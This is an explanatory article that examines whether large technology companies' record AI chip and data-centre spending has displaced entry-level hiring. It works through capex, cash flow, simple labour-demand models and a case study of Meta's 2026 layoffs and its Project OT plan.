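# AI chip spending and entry-level technology jobs

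## How chip spending could reduce hiring

In 2026 large technology companies spent a record amount on specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) and on data centres to house them. The same companies have hired few new graduates in recent years, and several have announced layoffs. It is still unclear whether the spending helped cause the weak hiring, and there are many rival explanations. AI may already do work that junior staff used to do. Companies may still have more people than they need after the pandemic hiring boom. Higher interest rates, a change in US tax law, remote work, offshoring and a growing supply of graduates may each have contributed.

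*Is AI Spending Replacing Hiring?*, by Dror Poleg, compares spending and employment at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram). All four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. From 2021 to the second quarter of 2026, their spending on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets rose by 398 per cent, while their combined number of employees rose by 3 per cent. Over the same period, advertised vacancies for software developers in the United States fell by 28 per cent.

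The gap has widened since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' investment, puts their spending between July and September 2026 at over $210 billion. That is 84 per cent, or nearly $100 billion, more than a year earlier. The four plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Software vacancies have recovered slightly from their low, but according to Poleg they were still well below the pre-pandemic level in August.

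The 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers outnumber the entire staff of the other three companies. The total therefore mostly reflects how many people Amazon needs to move parcels. Microsoft's staff grew by 23 per cent, from 181,000 in 2021 to 223,000 in 2026, according to TickerLeague, a site that compiles company statistics. Microsoft added 40,000 of those 42,000 people in the year to mid-2022. This rapid hiring stopped well before the steepest rise in chip spending. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of what they plan for 2026.

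Poleg acknowledges the other limits of the comparison. The vacancy index covers many employers besides these four. The investment total includes warehouses, replacement equipment and computing unrelated to AI. Headcount is an annual net figure, so a company that hired 20,000 people and lost 20,000 would show no change. Poleg writes that the chart cannot show that capital spending replaced jobs.

### Capital spending, profit and cash

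Companies account for a chip and a salary in different ways, and the difference affects when, and whether, one could squeeze the other.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, servers and buildings. Operating expense is the cost of running the business day to day, including most salaries. Salaries reduce profit in the year the company pays them, whereas a server's cost is charged against profit in yearly shares over its useful life, which is called depreciation. Alphabet generally assumes a life of six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to forty years for data centres, according to company remarks that Fitzgerald reproduces. Over a six-year life, $60 million of servers lowers profit by $10 million a year, while $60 million of salaries lowers profit by the full amount in the year they are paid.

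Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so it falls by the full price of the servers when the company pays for them, with no smoothing. A company can therefore report a healthy profit and run short of cash in the same quarter.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, which left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation in the quarter was only $8.4 billion. It had risen by 49 per cent in a year, while capital spending had risen by 114 per cent, so most of the cost of the new chips has yet to be deducted from Alphabet's profit. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's technical investment in the quarter went on servers and networking. If that share holds for the whole $51.4 billion,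 a rough calculation suggests that one quarter's purchases will reduce profit by about $1.4 billion a quarter for the next six years.

Chip spending was only part of the reason for the shortfall. Alphabet also paid more tax, was owed more by customers and built up stock, some of it probably AI chip systems that it plans to sell. Rijo calculates that such items worsened cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year before. Without that change, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $12 billion, even after the record capex.

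*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that free cash flow in the quarter was negative at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes his AI developer xAI) and positive at Microsoft. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, compared with plus $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Over twelve months, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together still took in $62 billion more than they spent, but Fitzgerald puts the surplus a year earlier at $209 billion.

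*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that in the third quarter of 2025 America's largest technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they "earned from operations". Earnings here probably means operating profit, since Alphabet and Meta both still had positive free cash flow that quarter. By either measure, money became tight only recently, whereas software vacancies were already falling in 2022 and 2023.

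All these capex figures are imperfect measures of AI spending. According to the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), capex overstates AI spending because it includes unrelated investment, but also understates it because it leaves out much of the data-centre capacity that companies lease from others. The understatement grows as companies lease more.

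### What the labour figures count

News reports about technology jobs draw on several measures that can move in different directions in the same month.

Announced job cuts are layoffs that employers say they plan to make. The best-known US count comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which recorded 52,050 announced cuts in technology in the first quarter of 2026, 40 per cent more than a year earlier, according to CFO Dive. Companies may make fewer cuts than they announce, or make them months later, and the count does not subtract the people those companies hire. Companies can also shrink without layoffs. Microsoft, for example, expected about $900 million in one-time charges for a voluntary retirement programme.

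Headcount falls some time after a company announces layoffs. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, only 1 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but that number still included about 8,000 people it had begun to lay off in May. Headcount also combines different kinds of work. According to its annual report, Microsoft has 223,000 employees, with 77,000 in product research and development and 89,000 in operations, which covers product support, consulting, manufacturing and running data centres. A company could halve its intake of junior programmers while recruiting data-centre technicians, and its total headcount would barely change.

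Researchers often use job postings because they respond quickly, but employers sometimes leave advertised jobs unfilled or fill jobs without advertising them. In *The Great Hiring Freeze*, Poleg finds that since 2023 the US job openings rate has been about 0.4 percentage points higher than its relationship with unemployment in the 2010s would imply. If employers now advertise more jobs than they fill, postings understate the weakness of hiring.

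Payroll employment is the number of jobs on employers' books. Poleg notes in *Tech employment growth by segment* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts these jobs by the employer's industry, not by what the worker does. A programmer at a bank counts under finance, and an accountant at a search company counts under information. The "information sector" cited in many news reports is therefore a rough proxy for technology work. Soto and colleagues add that programming-heavy occupations are concentrated in professional and technical services, outside that sector.

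The flows of hires and separations (all departures, whether by layoff, resignation or retirement) matter most for new graduates. In the first quarter of 2025, American private employers hired about 16.4 people for every 100 existing jobs and lost about 16.3, by Poleg's figures, so employment grew by 0.1 per 100. In 2000 they hired 26 per 100 each quarter. Total employment can hold steady at either pace, but the slower pace leaves far fewer openings for people who don't yet have a job. The information sector made 72,000 hires in October 2025, nearly 44 per cent fewer than in January 2022, according to Scheid (2025) at the financial-data company S&P Global. Its layoffs and discharges stood at 48,000, up from 20,000 at the start of 2024.

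None of these measures isolates entry-level jobs, meaning jobs for new graduates or people in their first years of work. Researchers need records that include a worker's age or seniority to study these jobs separately.

### From a coincidence to an argument

In September 2025, Axios' *Companies are choosing AI investment over hiring, big raises* brought the idea that AI investment was displacing workers to a wide audience. It reported that US employers had added 27,000 jobs a month between May and August, compared with 168,000 a month in 2024, while the stock market set records. It also cited a survey by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, in which 38 per cent planned to cut employment over the next six months and 89 per cent expected stable or higher capital spending. At least 27 per cent of the executives must therefore have expected both, though some of them may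 have expected spending only to remain stable. The Business Roundtable also did not ask whether the job cuts would pay for the spending.

Axios quoted Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in support, but he made a different point. He wrote that a data centre takes many people to build but "relatively few to operate". If the fastest-growing industries need little labour, share prices can soar while hiring stays sluggish. In this account, money flows to activities that never needed many employees, and no company gives up an employee to afford a chip. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Axios that AI might be part of the story for young graduates, but that job creation had slowed more broadly because the economy had slowed.

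Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, came closer to a causal claim that December. She told Scheid that AI was not yet replacing many jobs, but that companies were investing heavily in the hope that it soon would, and "that investment might be displacing hiring". In March 2026, a commentator named Conger made the claim more firmly, telling Fortune (2026) that "job cuts are funding AI expenditures". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since connected Meta's layoffs with the cost of computing. Poleg, though cautious about the chart, concludes in *The Great Hiring Freeze* that corporate budgets "moved from payroll to compute".

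These later versions all rely on budget competition, the claim that money committed to chips leaves a company less to spend on staff. A household with a fixed income would face that tradeoff, but a company can borrow, so spending more on chips does not necessarily leave it less for staff.

Suppose a company earns revenue *R* from *L* workers and *K* units of computing. A worker costs *w* a year and a unit of computing costs *q*. Write *R_L* for the extra revenue from one more worker, an amount that shrinks as the company hires more people for the same kind of work. A company that can borrow freely keeps hiring as long as the next worker brings in more than they cost, and stops when

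*R_L* = *w*.

If a programmer who costs $200,000 would bring in $250,000, the company gains by hiring them, however much it has just spent on chips. If it is short of cash, it can borrow the $200,000 and keep the extra $50,000, less interest.

Now suppose the company may spend no more than a total *B* on workers and computing together, so that *wL* + *qK* ≤ *B*. If the limit binds, the company stops hiring earlier, at

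*R_L* = *w*(1 + λ),

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the extra profit the company would make if the limit rose by one dollar. It measures how tight the limit is. When the limit does not bind, λ is zero and the free borrower's condition returns.

In an invented example, a company can hire programmers at $200,000 each. The tenth hire would add $290,000 of revenue, and each further hire would add $1,000 less than the one before. If the company can borrow freely, it hires 100 people, because the hundredth adds exactly $200,000. If it has only $16 million for new staff, it hires 80. The eightieth adds $220,000, so λ is 0.1. If its chip bill then rises by $2 million under the same overall spending limit, it can afford only 70 programmers. The seventieth adds $230,000, so λ rises to 0.15. The ten people it no longer hires would all have been profitable to employ.

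If finance is not limited, more computing changes hiring only by changing the value of an extra worker to the company. A small increase in *K* changes the number of workers by −*R_LK*/*R_LL* per unit. *R_LL* is negative because each extra worker adds less than the one before, so the change has the same sign as *R_LK*, the effect of extra computing on the value of an extra worker. The company hires more programmers if chips make them more productive, and fewer if chips do their work. At given wages and interest rates, chip spending therefore reduces a company's hiring only if finance is limited or chips replace labour.

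### Is money actually short?

The evidence mostly suggests that chip spending does not leave technology companies unable to afford new staff. These companies used to pay for data centres out of their own cash, but they have lately turned to the bond market. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). In the quarter that Alphabet ended with a $9.1 billion cash shortfall, it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, together more than four times the shortfall. A company that can raise this much money could pay the salary of any programmer it thought worth having.

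Executives, as well as lenders, can set the limit *B*, for instance because they have promised investors a certain profit margin or fear for the share price. The equation is the same either way. Investors showed some impatience in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.9 per cent, partly over worries about capex and cash flow, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. A self-imposed limit doesn't show up in the bond market, so it is hard to test. Outsiders must infer it from what executives say and from which companies make cuts.

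The kind of ceiling also affects the timing. If executives protect free cash flow, chip purchases reduce the money available for staff in the quarter when the company pays for the chips. If they protect profit, the pressure on staffing comes later and lasts longer, because depreciation builds up over years. A company could then cut jobs in 2028 because of chips it bought in 2026.

Payroll savings are small compared with capex, which is sometimes raised, with some justification, as an objection to the idea that chip spending reduces hiring. If an employee costs $300,000 a year in total (an assumption, and a generous one for junior staff), dismissing 1,000 people saves $300 million a year. Microsoft plans about $170 billion of capex for 2026, so that saving equals about fifteen hours of its spending. Payroll cuts cannot fund such a programme, but they can help close a small gap between a forecast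 and a target. A company that needs to find the last few hundred million dollars could cut hiring because a hiring plan is much easier to cancel than a half-built data centre.

### Chips in place of workers

Chips can also reduce hiring through automation, meaning AI that does tasks a company would otherwise hire someone to do. Even here the result is less certain than it seems, because cheaper computing pushes the demand for labour in two directions. Labour economists have a standard rule for the balance. When the price of computing changes by 1 per cent, a company's demand for labour changes by

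*s_K*(σ − η) per cent.

Here *s_K* is computing's share of the company's costs. Sigma (σ) measures how easily the company can swap computing for workers. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, the ratio of computing to workers rises by σ per cent. Eta (η) measures how strongly customers respond to price. If the product becomes 1 per cent cheaper, sales rise by η per cent.

For a company with *s_K* = 0.4 and σ = 1.5, a 10 per cent fall in the price of computing raises the ratio of computing to workers by 15 per cent. At constant output, the company would use 9 per cent more computing and 6 per cent fewer workers. But computing is 40 per cent of costs, so the product also becomes 4 per cent cheaper to make, and customers buy more if the company passes the saving on. With η = 1, sales rise by 4 per cent and the company needs 4 per cent more computing and labour than it would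 at constant output, so labour demand falls by 2 per cent overall. With η = 2, customers respond more strongly to the lower price, so sales rise by 8 per cent and labour demand rises by 2 per cent.

The rule holds for small changes, at a fixed wage, when doubling all inputs doubles output. It also assumes that the company lowers its prices. A company that keeps the saving as profit gains no extra sales, so its use of labour falls by the full 6 per cent. If the cost share *s_K* is 0.05 instead of 0.4, the 2 per cent fall shrinks to 0.25 per cent. The lower share is probably more realistic for a business that only rents some AI services.

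The rule concerns the price of computing, not the amount companies spend on it. Soto and colleagues report that the price of AI chips per unit of computing power has fallen steeply, which should encourage substitution. But Wells notes that consumer memory chips recently cost over 170 per cent more than a year earlier, because AI companies were outbidding other buyers. Record capital spending may therefore encourage automation if it reflects large purchases of cheap computing, but not if it reflects high prices for scarce components, which would discourage it.

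Another difficulty in using the hyperscalers' capex to measure automation of their own work is that they rent out much of what they build. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by Fitzgerald's figures. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew by 39.3 per cent in a year, to an annual rate of $184 billion. If an insurer rents AWS chips and stops recruiting claims clerks, Amazon's capex has reduced hiring at the insurer without replacing any of Amazon's own staff. Meta sells little capacity to outsiders, since advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the quarter, but a chip that selects advertisements or answers users' questions does not necessarily do the work of a Meta employee either. Automation inside a company depends on how much AI its own teams use, and capex is a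 poor guide to that.

### Effects on other companies

An investment boom of this size could change wages and interest rates, which the analysis so far has assumed are fixed. Those changes might reduce hiring even at companies that don't buy AI chips, an effect economists call crowding out. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

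In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimated AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, some 2 per cent of US economic output, and examined three ways it might displace other activity, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. Hyperscalers and the companies that buy AI services may cut other technology spending. Data-centre projects draw labour and equipment away from other building work, helped by gross margins more than twice as high. The surge in AI-related debt raises borrowing costs for everyone else, but the economists estimated that this effect was small, adding 0.05 percentage points to corporate borrowing costs and reducing investment outside AI by perhaps $10 billion.

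An example shows how little this increase matters for hiring. Suppose that a new graduate costs a company $100,000 more than they produce while they learn, then brings it a gain of $120,000 three years later. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that gain is worth about $103,700 today, so the hire is worthwhile. At 7 per cent it is worth about $98,000, and the company is better off leaving the post empty. A rise from 5 to 5.05 per cent lowers the value by only about $150, which would change almost no one's decision. Interest rates can affect entry-level hiring, but on Goldman's estimate AI borrowing has not moved them enough to have much effect.

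The estimate has limits. Twelve-month free cash flow at the four largest spenders fell by 59 per cent between the second and third quarters, so their need to borrow has probably grown since August. An economy-wide average also reveals little about decisions inside one company. When chip spending displaces other technology spending at the hyperscalers, which closely resembles budget competition, the effect barely shows in national output because the money only moves from one use to another.

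### What each explanation predicts

Budget competition, automation and higher borrowing costs can each explain why a company that spends heavily on chips hires few new graduates. They differ in where else hiring should be weak. In the table below, AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is used for.

| | Budget competition | Automation | Dearer credit |
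|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Heavy chip buyers whose cash no longer covers their capex comfortably | Companies that use AI in their own work, including many that own no data centres | Companies that depend on loans or outside investors, whether or not they use AI |
| Which workers | Anyone whose work the company can postpone or drop, including recruiters and sales staff | People in AI-exposed occupations, especially beginners with routine tasks | New hires in general, especially trainees who pay off late |
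| When | Mainly from 2025, as free cash flow shrinks, and perhaps later through depreciation | After capable AI tools appeared in late 2022, and more strongly as they improve | From 2022, when interest rates rose, with some relief when they fall |

Workers' ages help less than one might hope in distinguishing the explanations. Automation gives the clearest reason to expect young workers to suffer most, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects younger workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. But a company that wants to save money quickly, for whatever reason, usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and a hiring freeze always affects people the company does not yet employ. In the trainee example, young people lose out whether credit is expensive or the budget is tight. A fall in junior hiring is therefore weak evidence for automation unless it is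 concentrated in occupations exposed to AI.

Comparisons between companies are more informative. If automation is the main cause, insurers and banks that use AI heavily should cut junior hiring about as much as hyperscalers with similar uses, but if budget competition is, they should keep hiring. One early test, Liu and Webber's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), gives the automation explanation little support. It matched US job advertisements with a Census Bureau survey of AI use and found no reduction in postings at companies or industries that had adopted more AI. However, it looked at total postings, so a rise in other vacancies could have masked a fall in junior programming ones.

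In Ullrich's version of the argument, hiring could fall before any automation takes place, if executives leave posts empty because they expect AI to do the work in two years. The fall would occur at the companies that believe most strongly in AI, which tend to be the ones buying chips, so from outside it would look very much like budget competition. The difference would show when money became plentiful again, because a company that had been short of cash would resume hiring and one waiting for better AI would not.

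The hyperscalers' recent hiring only partly fits the theory of budget competition. Alphabet's headcount rose by almost 8,900, or 5 per cent, between September 2024 and September 2025, while its quarterly capex grew by 83 per cent (Alphabet, 2025). Meta's headcount rose by 6 per cent in 2025, when it had $43.6 billion of free cash flow (Meta, 2026). Both increases fit the theory, in which capex does not reduce hiring while cash is ample. Meta's large layoffs fit less well. They began in May 2026, in a quarter when its free cash flow was only $784 million, but it had generated almost $25 billion in the second half of 2025 alone. Microsoft's job cuts are harder to explain. It was the only large spender with positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, yet its headcount had already fallen by 5,000 in the year to June, the first annual decline since 2016, while its revenue grew by 18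 per cent, as GeekWire reported. Budget competition could explain that fall only if Microsoft's executives were limiting payroll much more tightly than the company's cash required.

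## Meta's 2026 layoffs and its data-centre budget

Meta is the clearest case so far of a company that says chips and staff compete for the same money. In April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told employees that this was why he was about to lay off a tenth of them. Internal documents that Reuters later reviewed suggest that executives also hoped AI would take over much of the work, a motive Zuckerberg had denied. Meta's accounts don't show which motive mattered more, but they do show how much of the chip bill the layoffs could have covered.

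### Headcount and capex since 2021

The figures below come from Meta's annual results. The last row combines Meta's headcount in June 2026 with the capex forecast it gave in October.

| Year | Employees at year end | Change | Capex | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71,970 | | $19.2 billion | |
| 2022 | 86,482 | +20% | $32.0 billion | +67% |
| 2023 | 67,317 | −22% | $28.1 billion | −12% |
| 2024 | 74,067 | +10% | $39.2 billion | +40% |
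| 2025 | 78,865 | +6% | $72.2 billion | +84% |
| 2026 | 75,472 (June) | −4% since December | $135–145 billion (forecast) | +87% to +101% |

In November 2022 Meta began laying off 11,000 people, about 13 per cent of its workforce (Fortune, 2023), but the 2022 headcount still included most of them. In March 2023 it announced a second round, which cut another 10,000 jobs (CGTN, 2026). Zuckerberg called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency" and began removing middle managers. Quartz attributes these cuts to overhiring during the pandemic and a steep fall in the share price. Capex may have contributed to the November round, since it had risen by two-thirds in 2022, but in 2023 Meta cut both staff and capex.

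Meta's headcount and capital spending moved in the same direction every year from 2022 to 2025. If the two shared a fixed budget, they would probably have moved in opposite directions in at least some years. It seems more likely that both rose and fell with the advertising business, which pays for nearly everything at Meta.

Meta's headcount and data-centre spending diverged only in 2026, and gradually. Meta reported 78,450 employees in September 2025, 8 per cent more than a year earlier. It added about 400 people in the next three months, then shrank by about 900 in the first quarter of 2026, to a reported 77,986, before the company-wide layoffs began.

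### From the budget review to the layoffs

Both motives for the layoffs go back to the autumn of 2025. By October Meta was using an internal "AI-Native Playbook" to encourage teams to reorganise into small groups equipped with AI tools, according to Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. In November Zuckerberg reviewed the 2026 budget and asked executives to find 10 per cent savings across the board, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2025). He wanted deeper cuts at Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses.

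In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for the year. That month Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up a plan called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation, which Reuters described in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under the plan, AI would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise it. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 per cent, partly by moving people to new units. A human-resources executive projected layoffs in two waves, in May and November, that would together be at least as large as the cuts of 2022–23, when Meta laid off about 25 per cent of its staff.

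Reuters first reported the planned layoffs in March. Its sources said Meta wanted to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare for automation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). Meta called the report speculative. On 23 April it confirmed that it would lay off 10 per cent of its staff, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open posts unfilled. Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, wrote in a memo that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to Ruwitch's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

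Six days after announcing the layoffs, Meta raised its capital spending forecast to $125–145 billion. The extra $10 billion is therefore unlikely to have prompted the layoffs, although executives may have known it was coming. The January forecast is a more likely cause, since it already implied a rise of at least 59 per cent on 2025.

At a company meeting on 30 April, Zuckerberg linked the layoffs to Meta's spending on computing infrastructure. He said the company had "two major cost centers", computing infrastructure and "people-oriented things". Investing more in one left less capital for the other, he said, so Meta had to "take down the size of the company somewhat". Paul, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reports that Zuckerberg also called the layoffs unrelated to the new AI-native structure and to Meta's work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Zuckerberg said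 that getting staff to work more efficiently with AI tools "is not the thing that's driving layoffs", but added that they would see how that developed.

Zuckerberg had given investors a different account on Meta's January earnings call, saying that a single very talented person was starting to complete projects that used to need big teams. He had also claimed that output per engineer had risen by 30 per cent since early 2025, and that the heaviest users of AI tools had improved by 80 per cent in a year. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* offers two compatible explanations for the difference. The gains may still have been too small to decide how many people Meta needed, or Zuckerberg may have been choosing his words for employees who were about to lose colleagues.

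Project OT makes the denial harder to accept in full. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Meta confirmed the project to Reuters, describing it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work. Meta also said that it had never planned to cut 60 per cent of its workforce, that the scenarios always allowed for redeployment, and that nobody had assumed it would carry out all of them. This is a fair defence against the most alarming reading of the documents. But if one project covered both cost-cutting and the redesign of teams around AI, the layoffs and the redesign were at least partly related.

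### How much the layoffs save

If each of the 8,000 people laid off cost Meta $400,000 a year (an assumption discussed below), the layoffs save $3.2 billion a year. That is about 2.4 per cent of one year's capex at the $135 billion midpoint of Meta's April forecast, or less than nine days of that spending.

The same saving is much larger relative to the spending's annual effect on profit. Meta depreciates most of its servers over about five and a half years. If all $135 billion went on assets with that life, depreciation would reduce annual profit by $24.5 billion, and the $3.2 billion saving would offset 13 per cent of that reduction.

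The two percentages differ by a factor of exactly 5.5, the chips' assumed life in years. The 2.4 per cent compares one year's saving with one year's purchases, and it shows that the layoffs could not cover the cash cost of the chips. The 13 per cent compares the saving with the part of the purchase that counts against profit each year, so it measures how much of the chips' effect on reported earnings the layoffs offset.

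Several of the assumptions behind the 13 per cent are doubtful. Buildings last much longer than servers, so if 40 per cent of the money went on buildings with a life of 25 years, the yearly charge would be about $17 billion and the saving would offset 19 per cent of it. Meta also buys chips every year, but the yearly saving from these 8,000 layoffs would not grow. A second $135 billion in 2027, all spent on servers, would raise the yearly charge to about $49 billion and reduce the share offset to 6.5 per cent. Depreciation starts only when equipment enters use, so some of the charge from 2026 purchases will come later.

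Comparing the payroll saving with Meta's second-quarter results requires fewer of these assumptions. Depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) came to $6.4 billion, $2 billion more than a year earlier. A payroll saving of $0.8 billion a quarter would offset 40 per cent of that increase. The saving matters because Meta promised investors in January that its operating profit for 2026 would exceed that of 2025, and repeated the promise in July. Operating profit in the first half of the year was $3.7 billion higher than a year earlier. With a margin that thin, an annual saving of $3.2 billion would help Meta keep its promise.

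Meta does not report total pay per employee to compare with the $400,000, but it does report share-based pay, the cost it records for stock awarded to staff. This came to $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $350,000 per employee at an annual rate. Assuming salary and benefits add $200,000, the average employee costs about $550,000 and the saving rises to $4.4 billion, or 3.3 per cent of capex and 18 per cent of the simple depreciation charge.

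That is probably too high for the people who left. A few enormous stock awards raise the average, and the layoffs reached recruiters and sales staff, who presumably earn less than AI researchers. So $400,000 may not be far off. Stock also reduces profit without using cash when Meta awards it. If half of the $400,000 takes the form of stock, the direct cash saving is only $1.6 billion a year, or 1.2 per cent of capex. (Meta does spend cash on the taxes due when employees receive their shares, so the true figure is somewhat higher.)

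Very little of this saving arrives in 2026. At $3.2 billion a year, the layoffs would save about $2 billion between 20 May and the end of December, but Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs, about $147,000 for each person. That leaves $0.8 billion, or less if Meta also paid people during a notice period. The 6,000 unfilled posts would have cost a further $2.4 billion a year at the same rate. Including them brings the total annual saving to $5.6 billion, or 4 per cent of capex and 23 per cent of the simple depreciation charge, although the $2.4 billion is a saving against Meta's plans, since it was not yet paying those salaries.

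Meta found far more money elsewhere than the layoffs save. It bought back $22.9 billion of its own shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Stopping the buybacks freed about fourteen times as much as the layoffs save in six months. Meta also raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter and ended June with $90.3 billion in cash and securities, so lenders had not imposed whatever limit Zuckerberg had in mind at the April meeting. Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in the half-year, more than five times the payroll saving over the same period.

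### Who left and who arrived

Quartz lists Reality Labs, recruiting, sales, global operations and the Facebook social division among the units facing cuts in May. Meta had separately announced about 700 layoffs at Reality Labs in April. Some of these cuts can be explained without AI. Meta had just closed 6,000 vacancies, so it needed fewer recruiters, and Zuckerberg had wanted for months to spend less on virtual reality.

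Engineers lost their jobs at about the same rate as other staff. Klaric (2026) puts the figure for engineers at roughly 10 per cent in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. If AI coding tools had been the main reason for the layoffs, one would expect programmers to have lost their jobs at a higher rate than sales staff.

The teams shrank by much more than that, however. Infrastructure and product groups lost a further 20–30 per cent of their engineers to data labelling, the work of preparing examples from which AI models learn, and Klaric reports that some teams ended up 30–40 per cent smaller. In total, Meta transferred about 7,000 people to AI-related work. These transfers count against the budget explanation, because transferred engineers still draw salaries. They fit better with the explanation that Meta wanted to find out how small its teams could get. Zuckerberg said something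 close to this in a June memo quoted in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mstakes' in AI Workforce Shift* (Paul and Babu, 2026). He wrote that the new roles had let Meta shrink teams "knowing that if we make mistakes" it could move some people back.

Much less is known about junior staff. Meta's results do not divide employees by age or seniority, and little can be learned from the reported list of units about who was in their first years of work. The 6,000 unfilled posts probably matter more to new graduates than the layoffs do, but Meta has not said how many were entry-level. Some signs suggest that it came to prefer experienced people. The planning documents describe "talent-dense" teams, and under the playbook, "pods" of three to five generalists called builders replaced groups of 10 to 20 specialists. A pod of three would seem to have little room for a trainee, but this is an inference from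 the design, and pods may still recruit graduates.

Meta's staff fell by more than the 8,000 people it laid off. The June headcount still included them but was already about 3,400 lower than in December, so other departures must have outnumbered new hires. Subtracting the 8,000 leaves about 67,500 employees, almost exactly as many as Meta had at the end of 2023, after its previous layoffs.

Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers in 2025, and some offers reached $100 million in total pay, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by HR Dive. In October 2025, Meta warned investors that employee pay, particularly for AI talent, would be its second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, The Independent reported.

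It is unclear how much these people cost in total. As an upper limit, if 50 of them each received $100 million over four years, they would cost $1.25 billion a year, enough to employ about 3,100 people at $400,000 each. Most of the offers were presumably much smaller.

Total share-based pay rose by $4.7 billion, or 52 per cent, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while headcount hardly changed. Depreciation of Meta's chips and buildings rose by less, $4.1 billion. Fifty recruits cannot account for such a large increase in share-based pay, and Meta does not say how much went to other AI hires, to executives or to existing staff it wanted to keep. But the increase complicates the idea that Meta was shifting money from people to machines, because its spending on people was still rising in the first half of 2026. Junior staff may have been competing for a place in the budget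 partly with much better-paid colleagues.

### Why the November layoffs did not go ahead

Hours before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. In June he told staff that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

If chip spending was driving the layoffs, it was odd for Meta to stop them while its capital expenditure (capex) was rising. Capex rose from $19.8 billion in the first quarter to $31.1 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third, when free cash flow turned negative. In October Meta raised the low end of its full-year capex forecast again, to $135 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Subtracting what it had already spent leaves $49–59 billion for the fourth quarter. Its operations had generated about $33 billion in cash a quarter. Even if the entire $10 billion revenue increase that Meta forecast for the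 fourth quarter became cash, its operating cash flow would be at least $6 billion less than its capex.

The state of the technology explains the timing better. According to Politis' summary of the Reuters investigation, code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose by 220 per cent in a year, but changes that reached users rose by only 36 per cent. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 per cent, and staff spent 70 per cent more time resolving them. In July Zuckerberg told employees that AI agents had not improved as fast as he had expected, though he predicted progress within three to six months. Meta has also retreated from its very flat structure, in which one manager could be responsible for up to 50 people. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September the company was asking some engineers in an important AI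 division whether they would like to lead teams again.

If executives had expected agents to replace staff, the agents' disappointing performance was a good reason to keep the staff. Meta's employees were also in open revolt. Many believed that Meta was tracking their keystrokes and mouse movements to train their replacements, and the share with a favourable view of the company in its internal survey had fallen from 74 to 55 per cent. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, but fear of losing the engineers he most wanted to keep would have been reason enough, however well the agents worked.

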